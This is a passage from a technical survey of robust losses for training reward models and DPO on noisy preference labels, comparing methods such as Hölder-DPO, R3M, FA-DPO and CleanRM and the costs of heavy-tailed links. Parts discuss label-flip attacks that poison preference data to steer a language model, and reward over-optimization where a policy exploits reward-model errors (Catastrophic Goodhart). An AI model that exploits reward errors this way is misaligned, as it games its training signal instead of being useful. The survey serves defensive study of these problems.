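Fujisawa and colleagues set $\gamma=2$ by default, which makes the loss $-3F^2+2F^3$. Its values at $z$ and $-z$ add up to −1, so Hölder-DPO at this setting is a symmetric loss. It is therefore immune to uniform flips, and the sizes of its rewards lose their meaning, as with other symmetric losses. The exact density-power divergence for a choice between two options would also include the probability of the option not chosen, and the margin that minimizes it would reproduce the recorded probability. Fujisawa and colleagues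 describe their approximation, which omits that probability, as coarse, but it may partly explain why the method performs so well under heavy random flips.

The next table compares weights after rescaling each loss to give a weight of 0.5 at a margin of zero.

| Loss | Margin 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −5 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Cauchy | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
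| Sigmoid | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.01 | <0.001 |
| Hölder-DPO ($\gamma=2$) | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.09 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

At a margin of −5, a label has about 14 times as much weight under the Cauchy link as under the sigmoid loss. Under the sigmoid loss, the weight decays exponentially, so an outlier's influence falls back to zero even if the gradient grows in proportion to the margin. The same growth would keep the influence constant under the Cauchy link.

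In experiments with artificially flipped labels, Hölder-DPO beat every other loss that Fujisawa and colleagues tried. In one, they trained a 12-billion-parameter model on OASST1, a multilingual set of conversations, with 40% of labels flipped. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the reference answers 64.7% of the time with Hölder-DPO, 60.2% with ordinary DPO and 59.9% with rDPO, the unbiased correction.

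### Finding the wrong labels

Hölder-DPO can also flag suspicious labels. A loss that ignores wrong labels should make the model fit only the correctly labeled share of the data, so Fujisawa and colleagues add a scale factor to the model and use its best value to estimate that share. They then flag the comparisons whose recorded choices have the lowest probability under the trained model, up to the estimated number of errors.

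This assumes that a correct model would give flipped labels almost no probability. That is reasonable for easy pairs, but on a near-tie a correct model would give the flipped label a probability close to one half.

On film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, the method with $\gamma=2$ estimated a flip rate of only 24%, though 93% of the labels it flagged were flips. With $\gamma=6$, it estimated 41%, and 83% of the flagged labels were flips. Choosing $\gamma$ to get the right estimate would therefore require already knowing the flip rate.

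Detection was nearly perfect on Golden HH, a version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4 rewrote low-quality responses. This is an easy case, because the rewritten responses are better or distinctive enough for models to recognize. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *When Human Preferences Flip* that ordinary DPO trained on the clean labels ranked 98.9% of test pairs correctly.

Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% of the labels in the original HH-RLHF data were wrong. Removing the flagged comparisons improved every loss that Fujisawa and colleagues tested, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the full data. So if a robust loss can find the bad labels, it may be more useful for cleaning a dataset than for training the final model.

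Not all the flagged examples looked like accidental errors, though. Many involved harmful requests where both responses gave the harmful information, so labellers had no good answer to choose. Removing such pairs may help because they are confusing, even if the labellers chose the response they intended.

### Which other losses redescend?

If gradients are bounded, as Fujisawa and colleagues assume, any loss whose weight falls to zero at large negative margins has redescending influence. They state that no earlier alignment method has this property, but the sigmoid loss does, and so does the loss Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, which puts a floor under the logistic curve.

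One of the five losses that they list as failing the test, Dr. DPO, also seems to pass it. They give its loss as

$$-\beta'\log \mathbb{E}\big[F^{1/\beta'}\big],$$

where the average runs over the dataset and $\beta'$ is a setting. Differentiating gives each comparison a weight proportional to $F^{1/\beta'}(1-F)$, which also falls to zero exponentially. Fujisawa and colleagues conclude that its influence tends to a constant instead, which doesn't follow from this formula.

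Dr. DPO is named after distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for the worst data distribution within some distance of the observed one. This normally gives more weight to high-loss comparisons. With a penalty on KL distance, the weight is proportional to $F^{-1/\beta'}(1-F)$, which grows exponentially as the margin becomes more negative. This is useful if the high-loss comparisons come from a neglected group of people, but harmful if those comparisons are mislabelled. The Dr. DPO formula has the opposite sign in the exponent, so in effect it trains for the most favourable nearby distribution.

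*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPO-PRO, which takes the worst case over the preferences alone and keeps the prompts and responses fixed. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer response A. DPO-PRO allows the true share to lie anywhere in a range around 70% and trains on whichever end gives the higher loss. If the range runs from 55.5% to 84.5%, the reward margin that minimises the loss shrinks from 0.85 to 0.22. The method therefore discourages large reward margins when labellers are divided.

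With one label per pair, the recorded share is 0% or 100%, so the range has no width and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first, for example by treating 100% as 95%. If a label contradicts the model, the worst case is then a share above 95%, so DPO-PRO gives an outlying label more weight than label smoothing alone would.

### A correction for each comparison

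Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, gave each comparison its own correction $\delta$. Their method, R3M, adds $\delta$ to the margin and charges a penalty for using it:

$$-\log\sigma(z+\delta)+\lambda|\delta|.$$

The penalty keeps most corrections at exactly zero. For a given margin, the best correction is

$$\delta=\max\big\{\log(1/\lambda-1)-z,\;0\big\}.$$

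The corrected margin therefore never falls below $\log(1/\lambda-1)$. When the uncorrected margin $z$ is below that point, the loss is a straight line with slope $\lambda$. The weight of a comparison is thus the smaller of $\sigma(-z)$ and $\lambda$, so R3M is a logistic loss with a cap on the weight. With $\lambda=0.5$, every negative margin has a weight of 0.5, as under the Laplace link at matched scale.

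The capped loss is convex, unlike the Cauchy loss, but an outlier's weight never falls below the cap. As with the Laplace link, an outlier can still have unbounded influence through its leverage.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can recover the rewards about as accurately as training on clean data if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset, which excludes a constant flip rate. The theorem also sets the penalty so high that R3M makes no corrections. It uses $\lambda=1/n$ with a loss averaged over $n$ comparisons, which is equivalent to $\lambda=1$ in the formula above, and the logistic weight is always below 1. The guarantee therefore applies equally to an ordinary reward model, so the argument for using R3M instead depends on its experiments.

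One of those experiments reversed the labels on the pairs with the largest true differences in reward, the gross errors that heavy-tailed links should resist best. Simulated robots then learned to move using the resulting rewards, and a score of 1 means that they did as well as robots trained on the true reward. For the HalfCheetah robot, reversing 6.25% of labels gave a score of 0.94 with the ordinary loss and 0.90 with R3M. At the next level, the ordinary loss scored 0.84 and R3M 0.87. At the highest level, a quarter of the labels, the ordinary loss scored 0.09 and R3M 0.21, so the cap helped, but the robots still did far worse than those trained on the true reward.

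R3M also improved a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model trained on human labels with no added flips. Claude 3 Sonnet preferred its answers to those of the starting model 64.1% of the time on HH-RLHF, compared with 59.9% for DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, the figures were 62.1% and 57.7%. With 800 test prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

R3M made a nonzero correction to only 1.2% of the HH-RLHF comparisons, whereas Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% of the labels in the same dataset were wrong. The figures differ so much because R3M counts only comparisons that contradict the model strongly enough to reach a cap that the user chooses. Neither figure directly measures how often labellers erred.

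### Removing pairs with too much leverage

None of these losses helps with a wrong label that has extreme features but a margin close to zero. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) address this case in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They consider an attacker who reverses up to $K$ labels to steer a language model.

In a linear model with the logistic loss, let $v$ be the difference between the two responses' features. The gradient is $-\beta\sigma(-z)\,v$ for a correct label and $\beta\sigma(z)\,v$ for the reversed label. These differ by $\beta v$, whatever the parameters are, so a developer can calculate before training how much damage a flip on each pair could do. Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the largest feature differences, and a softer version reduces their weight instead.

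Neither version uses the labels, so the method removes correct labels along with wrong ones. Yang and colleagues found that it works best when the attacker targets the pairs with the largest differences. It also requires an upper limit on the number of flips.

Trim-K would complement a heavy-tailed link. At matched scale, reversing a label changes the gradient about half as much under the Cauchy link as under the logistic link at a margin of 2, and about a quarter as much at a margin of 4. At a margin of zero, the change is the same under both links, so only trimming helps there.

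### When some comparisons are more error-prone than others

Most of the methods so far treat errors as equally likely on every pair. Xu and colleagues drop this assumption. They use the logistic model with a floor, but give each pair its own flip rate $\varepsilon_x$. The weight of a comparison is

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(z)}{\varepsilon_x+(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(z)}\;\sigma(-z).$$

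It falls exponentially at large negative margins. A pair with a 50% flip rate has no weight, and above 50% the weight becomes negative, so the model learns the opposite of the recorded label.

The FA-DPO method estimates each comparison's flip rate with a logistic regression on the two responses' lengths, their current rewards and how predictable their wording is. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the language model. With correct flip rates and unlimited data, the method recovers the same model as training on clean labels would.

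One label per pair is not enough to separate a high flip rate from a small difference in reward. If people record a preference for response A 60% of the time, the true difference could be 0.41 with no flips, or 2 with a flip rate of 37%. FA-DPO can distinguish these cases only if its regression has the right form.

Xu and colleagues made that fairly easy in their simulations. They scored pairs with a randomly chosen logistic model of the same kinds of features and flipped the label of every pair above a threshold. The table shows how often a 1-billion-parameter model ranked UltraFeedback test pairs correctly.

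| Method | No flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| ROPO | 70.8% | 58.9% | 54.1% |
| rDPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

FA-DPO did about as well with 40% of labels flipped as with 20%, because it had learned which kinds of pairs to reverse. A heavy-tailed link could not do this, because if every label on long responses is wrong, the reward model has no correct labels on such pairs and the errors never become outliers. When Xu and colleagues added flips, they restricted the regression to length features to imitate an imperfect model of the errors, but length was also one of the features that determined the flips.

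The results without added flips are a better guide to human labels. In those results, FA-DPO's accuracy in ranking the test pairs was 4.8 percentage points higher than DPO's, but the answers the two models generated had nearly the same win rates, 66.9% and 67.0%.

### Help from neighbours and clean labels

Pan and colleagues proposed SelectiveRM alongside their estimates of label noise. The method evaluates a label using the reward model's predictions for similar responses. It uses labels on single responses, such as "good" or "bad", instead of comparisons.

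The method uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets of items with the smallest total penalty. It matches recorded labels to the model's predictions, and the penalty for a match is larger when the responses differ in meaning or when the label and the prediction disagree. A developer chooses what share of the labels to match, ideally the share that is correct. The labels with the largest penalties are left unmatched, so an outlying label among them loses all its weight.

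On HelpSteer with artificial label errors, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error of the predicted labels from 0.083 to 0.063. Most of this gain came from dropping labels, since a version that ignored the similarity between responses still reached 0.065. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the mean squared error was 0.089 for ordinary training, 0.062 for the version without similarity and 0.057 for the full method. Pan and colleagues warn that the method may fail when label errors are systematic, because the wrong labels on similar responses are then consistent.

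A small set of trusted labels can help in that case. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses clean labels equal to 5% of the training data to estimate two error rates for each response: the probability $\mu$ that a good response is marked bad, and the probability $\nu$ that a bad one is marked good. A small network predicts these rates, which CleanRM uses to correct the noisy labels. It adjusts the network until the corrected labels match the clean ones on similar responses.

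CleanRM then trains the reward model with an unbiased loss like rDPO's, but with separate error rates for each response. With a logistic loss, the weight of a "good" label that strongly contradicts the model tends to

$$\frac{1-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu},$$

which is never below 1. If both rates are 20%, it is 1.33. As with rDPO, outliers therefore keep at least as much weight as in ordinary training.

The next table shows how much of the variation in the clean test labels each method explained. A negative value means the method did worse than always predicting the average label.

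| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −19% | 38% | 65% |
| SelectiveRM | 29% | 46% | 77% |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 10% | 42% | 69% |
| CleanRM | 34% | 48% | 80% |

Estimating separate error rates made a large difference to CleanRM. When it assumed a single rate for every response, as rDPO does, it did worse than SelectiveRM, even though SelectiveRM had no clean labels. The errors in this test were artificial and varied with another reward model's predictions, so a single rate was bound to fit badly.

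Clean labels from experts could also reveal a bias that most labellers share, which no link or loss can correct by itself. Neither SelectiveRM nor CleanRM has a version for pairwise comparisons yet, and Pan and colleagues leave that extension of CleanRM to future work.

### The losses side by side

In the table, a loss is "bounded" if a single label's loss cannot exceed some fixed value, and "convex" if it is convex as a function of the margin. For SelectiveRM and CleanRM, which score single responses, the score replaces the margin.

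| Method | Weight at very negative margins | Bounded loss? | Convex? | What the developer must supply | Errors it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic link | Tends to 1 | No | Yes | Nothing | Near-ties decided by chance |
| Student-t and Cauchy links | Falls like $\nu/\lvert z\rvert$ | No | No | Degrees of freedom | A few gross errors on easy pairs |
| Two-temperature loss | Falls like a power of $\lvert z\rvert$ | Yes | No | Two temperatures | Gross errors on easy pairs |
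| Logistic with a floor | Falls exponentially | Yes | No | Flip rate | Uniform flips |
| cDPO (label smoothing) | Tends to $1-\varepsilon$ | No | Yes | Amount of smoothing | Overconfidence, not wrong labels |
| rDPO (unbiased correction) | Tends to $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$ | No | Yes | Flip rate | Uniform flips, with plenty of data |
| Sigmoid loss | Falls exponentially | Yes | No | Nothing | Uniform flips |
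| Ramp loss | Zero below −1 | Yes | No | Nothing | Uniform flips |
| ROPO's loss | Tends to the logistic share | No | If the logistic share is at least half | Mix of the two losses | Uniform flips |
| Hölder-DPO | Falls exponentially | Yes | No | $\gamma$ | Uniform flips |
| DPO-PRO | Tends to a constant, at most 1 | No | Yes | Several labels per pair and the width of the range | Divided opinions |
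| R3M | Constant at $\lambda$ | No | Yes | $\lambda$ | A few gross errors |
| Trim-K | Zero for removed pairs, tends to 1 for the rest | No | Yes | Upper limit on the number of flips | Flips on pairs with extreme features |
| FA-DPO | Falls exponentially | Yes | No | Features that predict errors | Errors that follow those features |
| SelectiveRM | Zero once a label drops out | In effect | No | Share of labels to keep | Labels that clash with similar responses |
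| CleanRM | Tends to a constant, at least 1 | No | Yes | A small set of clean labels | Errors that vary between responses |

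## What does a heavier tail cost?

A heavy-tailed link protects a reward model by giving little weight to labels that contradict it. This is harmful when the label is right and the model is wrong. The link also changes the rewards on pairs that everyone labels correctly, because a strong preference requires a larger difference in reward.

### Correct labels that look like outliers

A heavy-tailed link makes the loss $-\log F$ non-convex in the margin. The loss is convex only if the comparison weight never falls as the margin becomes more negative. At matched scale, every link has a weight of 0.5 at a margin of zero, so a convex loss must give at least that weight to every label that contradicts the model. The loss then grows by at least half a unit for each unit the margin falls below zero, so $F(-u)$ can't exceed $\tfrac12 e^{-u/2}$. Any heavy-tailed link eventually exceeds this bound. The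 Laplace link, whose weight stays at exactly 0.5 for labels that contradict the model, discounts outliers as much as a convex loss allows.

A heavier tail can slow a model's recovery from its mistakes. Suppose a model gives a correct label a margin of −20, and each training step on that label raises the margin by 0.1 times the comparison weight. Returning to zero takes about 210 steps under the logistic link, 730 under the Student-t with three degrees of freedom and 2,040 under the Cauchy. The gap is smaller from −5, where it takes about 60, 80 and 154 steps respectively.

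A model can also get stuck. Imagine a reward model with one feature, how confident an answer sounds, and one coefficient $b$. In five of every six comparisons, labellers prefer the answer that is more confident by 1 unit. In the sixth, the answer that is more confident by 10 units is a bold falsehood, and the labeller rightly rejects it. The loss on the six labels is

$$-5\log F(b)-\log F(-10b).$$

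Under the logistic link, this has a single minimum at $b=-0.10$. Under the Cauchy link it has two, one at $b=-0.08$ with a loss of 4.06 and a worse one at $b=1.57$ with a loss of 4.88. If $b$ starts above about 0.63, gradient descent with small steps ends at the worse minimum. The sixth label then has a margin of −15.7 and a weight of only 0.06, so the model keeps rewarding confidence.

A warm start would avoid this. Training with the logistic loss first brings $b$ to −0.10, and switching to the Cauchy loss then moves it only to −0.08. Starting with a large $\nu$ and gradually lowering it should work similarly, because a Student-t link with a large $\nu$ is close to the normal link, whose loss is convex.

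But a warm start helps only if the first fit is roughly right. If the sixth label were the mistake, 1.57 would be the better answer, and the warm start would lead away from it. The logistic fit would already have given the wrong label a positive margin, so the Cauchy loss would no longer treat it as an outlier.

Non-convexity may matter less for a neural reward model than these examples suggest, because a deep network's loss is not convex in its parameters under any link. Margins also start near zero, where the Student-t and Cauchy losses are convex, so a new reward model is rarely confidently wrong. Non-convexity is a greater danger when developers continue training an existing reward model on new labels that contradict it.

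### Stretched rewards

The next table gives the reward difference that each link needs to express a given preference, at matched scale.

| Share who prefer the better response | Logistic | Student-t ($\nu=3$) | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 6.7 | 40.5 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 15.0 | 405 |

Cutting the share of dissenters by a factor of ten adds 2.3 to the logistic difference but multiplies the Cauchy difference by about ten.

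Training approaches these values slowly. A correctly ranked pair with a margin of 10 has a comparison weight of about 0.004 under the Cauchy link and 0.00005 under the logistic. A hundred thousand such pairs have as much weight as about 830 near-ties under the Cauchy link, but only 9 under the logistic. Easy pairs therefore keep widening the reward differences, but slowly. With the same step size as before and unanimous labels, a margin takes about 1,000 steps to reach 4.6 under the logistic link and 540,000 to reach 40.5 under the Cauchy. A reward model trained for one pass would probably fall well short of the largest differences in the table.

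Any stretching that does occur matters in reinforcement learning. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) use the standard result that the best language model under a KL penalty is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training therefore multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by the exponential of their reward difference divided by $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, this factor for a 99% preference is 99 under the logistic link and about $4\times10^{17}$ under the Cauchy link.

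A larger $\beta$ does not solve the problem, because training would then almost ignore ordinary preferences. Under the logistic link, a 99.9% preference multiplies the relative probability by 999. To get the same factor under the Cauchy link, $\beta$ would have to be about 59 times as large. A 90% preference would then multiply the relative probability by only 1.07, compared with 9 under the logistic link.

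Stretching also makes the reward model's mistakes more dangerous. Suppose one response in a million has a flaw, and the reward model wrongly predicts that 99% of people would prefer such a response to an ordinary one. With $\beta=1$, reinforcement learning would raise the flaw's frequency to about one in 10,000 under the logistic link and to nearly 100% under a fully stretched Cauchy link.

Fresh labels can correct such mistakes if they cover the right responses. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a simple case with $K$ kinds of bad response, all rare and overrated. If $K = 100$ and these kinds together make up one response in a thousand, their theorem implies that even 71,000 labels on ordinary samples would probably leave at least a dozen kinds uncorrected. About 1,500 labels would probably correct them all if the samples came from their "envelope" distribution, which favours responses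 that some plausible reward function would make common. This assumes enough optimization to expose the errors.

### Heavy-tailed links and heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy tails in the reward model's error, which is the difference between a response's learned reward and its true value. They look at how this error is distributed across responses, whereas a link describes the noise in labellers' choices. A reward model trained with a Cauchy link can have light-tailed errors, and one trained with a logistic link can have heavy-tailed errors.

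They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original language model, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. To raise the average by about $c$, the policy needs to produce responses with rewards above a high threshold $t$ only a fraction $c/t$ of the time. The KL cost is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(r>t)},$$

where $P(r>t)$ is the original model's probability of such a response. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost falls to zero as $t$ increases. If the tail comes from errors, the policy can earn this reward without being any more useful than the original model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, loosening the penalty instead leads to arbitrarily high true value, provided that true value is itself light-tailed and has no upper limit.

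The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed. For example, the rewards that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were approximately normal.

Stretching large reward differences can turn a light-tailed reward distribution into a heavy-tailed one. Suppose a response's reward exceeds that of a fixed reference response by $u$ under the logistic link. For the same preference probability, the difference under the Cauchy link is about $0.4\,e^{u}$ when $u$ is large. Normally distributed logistic rewards would then have a lognormal upper tail under the Cauchy link, which is heavy. A Student-t link would also give a heavy tail, since its differences grow like $e^{u/\nu}$. A real reward model's outputs are bounded, so the theorem does not apply literally, but very large rewards could still cause similar problems.

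In the closest experiment, from *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised the size of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on these rewards and judged it with a stronger reward model. The transformation made over-optimization much worse, even though it leaves the order of the rewards unchanged. Under a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising, while the judge's score rose at first and then collapsed. A Cauchy link stretches rewards differently, so the experiment shows that stretching can cause harm, but not how much a Cauchy link would cause.

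One remedy is to replace the KL penalty with Rényi divergence, as Zhang and colleagues did, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily. At order 2, the best policy multiplies a response's original probability by an amount proportional to $r-t$, where $t$ is a threshold, or by zero if the reward is below $t$. Above the threshold, the probability then grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. In their experiments, the judge's score typically rose and then levelled off. Their theorem doesn't cover lognormal rewards, whose tails are too heavy. But lognormal rewards have finite variance, and by Hölder's inequality that is enough to keep the average reward bounded at order 2.

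### Rescaling the reward afterwards

A developer can also undo the stretching before reinforcement learning begins. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that even ordinary Bradley-Terry rewards overstate small improvements. Going from a response that beats a reference answer 99% of the time to one that beats it 99.9% of the time multiplies the relative probability by 10 when $\beta=1$. They replace the reward with

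$$\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}}),$$

the log-probability of beating the reference, and the factor falls to 1.01.

Their derivation only requires the link to give the probability of beating the reference, so a developer with a Cauchy link can use $\log F(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ as the transformed reward. If both links fit the same probabilities, the transformed rewards are identical and the stretching disappears. In the one-in-a-million example, with an ordinary response as the reference, the flaw's frequency would only double, to about two in a million.

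The method needs a sensible reference for every prompt. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used an estimate of the 85th percentile reward among 64 sampled responses, and for harmlessness they used stock refusals. With logistic reward models, the transformed rewards gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than the raw ones.

Kwa and colleagues warn that limiting rewards can do harm when the stakes are heavy-tailed. For instance, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards gets no extra reward for enormous gains and no extra penalty for enormous losses. The log-probability is safer than clipping in one respect. It limits only the gains, so a response that almost everyone rejects still gets a very low score.

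Neither remedy is necessary when the developer only picks the best of several responses, because stretching doesn't change their order.

### Strong preferences

In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) show that small changes in strong preferences can greatly change a model's predictions for other pairs. Suppose labellers compare responses A and B with a poor response C, but never with each other. If $p_{AC}$ is the probability that A beats C and $p_{CB}$ the probability that C beats B, the model predicts

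$$p_{AB}=F\big(F^{-1}(p_{AC})+F^{-1}(p_{CB})\big).$$

In the paper's example, B beats C 98% of the time. If A beats C 98.01% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A and B are almost evenly matched. If A beats C 99.99% of the time, it predicts that A beats B 99.5% of the time (the paper prints 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%). Raising A's win rate against C by about two percentage points therefore raises its predicted win rate against B by almost 50.

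Their theorem covers any smooth, symmetric, strictly increasing link, including the Cauchy. The rate of change is

$$\frac{\partial p_{AB}}{\partial p_{AC}}=\frac{f(r_A-r_B)}{f(r_A-r_C)},$$

which is largest when A and B have equal rewards. The table gives this maximum for three strengths of preference over C.

| Share who prefer A to C | Logistic | Student-t ($\nu=3$) | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
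| 90% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 99% | 25 | 62 | 1,013 |
| 99.9% | 250 | 1,280 | 101,000 |

The Cauchy link's predictions are more sensitive to small changes in win rates than the logistic link's, but over a narrower range. If B beats C 99% of the time, the logistic link's predicted chance that A beats B rises from 25% to 75% as A's win rate against C goes from 97.1% to 99.7%. Under the Cauchy link, the same rise happens between 98.97% and 99.03%. Outside that range, the Cauchy prediction is more stable. When A beats C 99% of the time and B beats C 98% of the time, the predicted chance that A beats B changes 4 times as fast as A's win rate against C under the Cauchy link, and 22 times as fast under the logistic link.

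No realistic dataset could measure a win rate that precisely. Even with 1,000 labels on one pair, a 99% win rate has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. That error makes the logistic reward difference of 4.6 uncertain by 0.3, and the Cauchy difference of 40.5 uncertain by about 13.

Xu and Kankanhalli also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on made-up preferences among dogs, cats and birds. They fixed one preference at 99%, varied a second and left out the third. The model's preference on the missing pair went from nearly 0% to nearly 100% after fairly small changes in the data, though not always where the theory predicted.

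They describe a trade-off between representing strong preferences faithfully and keeping predictions stable. Random flips happen to help with stability, because at a flip rate of 10% no recorded preference exceeds 90%. Comparing good responses directly with each other is a better solution. Rankings of three or more responses may also help, because Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the ranking version of Bradley-Terry is sensitive over a smaller range of probabilities.

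### Experts and minorities

A label that contradicts the model may come from the only labeller who noticed a problem. Suppose a reward model has learned to favour fluent medical answers and gives a fluent but dangerous one a margin of 10 over a plain, correct one. A doctor who prefers the correct answer produces a label with a margin of −10. Under the Cauchy link, it takes ten such labels to influence training as much as one would under the logistic link, because the Cauchy link reduces the influence of the doctor's label exactly as much as that of a misclick with the same margin.

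A heavier tail reduces a pair's influence on parameters it shares with other pairs, even when many people label the pair and the fitted probability reflects the minority's share. If 5% of labellers disagree with the majority, the pull on each side at the best fit is about an eighth as strong under the Cauchy link as under the logistic. The model therefore learns less from minority views that could have generalized to other pairs.

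Losses that discount outliers faster are worse in this respect. At a margin of −10, a logistic link with a 5% floor gives the doctor's label a weight of 0.0008, so it would take about 1,200 such labels to match the influence of one under the ordinary logistic loss. Because the Cauchy weight declines slowly, some errors keep their influence, but a persistent minority can also change the model's predictions.

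A safer approach is to recheck pairs with a low weight. Developers can ask a second person to judge each pair, preferably someone with relevant expertise.

### Choosing the tail and the scale

Developers have to choose $\nu$ using data that contain the errors they want to resist. Random flips make differences in accuracy between settings harder to detect, though they don't bias the comparison. If 20% of the held-out labels are flipped, a one-point difference in accuracy shrinks to 0.6 points, and detecting it takes almost three times as many pairs. Errors that labellers share are worse, because a setting that reproduces them scores higher on the held-out labels. A small set of carefully checked labels avoids both problems.

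The scale of the link also affects how fast the model learns. Doubling the width $s$ in $-\log F(z/s)$ halves the gradient at a given $z/s$ and doubles the change in $z$ needed to move the probability by a given amount. Under plain gradient descent, the predicted probabilities therefore change a quarter as fast. For the same reason, a model with the textbook Cauchy link at first learns about 1.6 times as fast as one with the matched-scale version.

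Kruzhilov demonstrates the effect in DPO, where $\beta$ acts as the inverse of the width. Across a twentyfold range of $\beta$, the initial gradient was proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2%. With a fixed learning rate, the final KL divergence from the original model was 0.04 per token at $\beta=0.0005$, peaked at 0.83 at $\beta=0.002$ and fell to 0.54 at $\beta=0.01$. The gradients at the smallest $\beta$ were too weak to move the model far, even though that setting allows the most movement in theory.

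Adam, the optimizer that most language-model developers use, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. This cancels the change in gradient size unless the gradients are tiny, and Kruzhilov calculates that they are far from tiny at ordinary values of $\beta$. But the probabilities still change half as fast when the width doubles, because the rewards must change twice as much to produce the same change in probability.

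A model that learns more slowly can look robust because it has had less opportunity to fit the wrong labels. A wide Cauchy link could therefore beat the logistic link on noisy data even if its tail made no difference. Similar loss curves do not rule this out. Two of Kruzhilov's runs, with different values of $\beta$ and different learning rates, had nearly identical validation losses, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and their win rates on a standard benchmark by about 14 percentage points. Kruzhilov did not test noisy labels, but experiments that do should include logistic runs at several lower learning rates. If one of these runs is as robust to the wrong labels as the Cauchy run, the heavy tail is probably not the reason for the Cauchy link's robustness.
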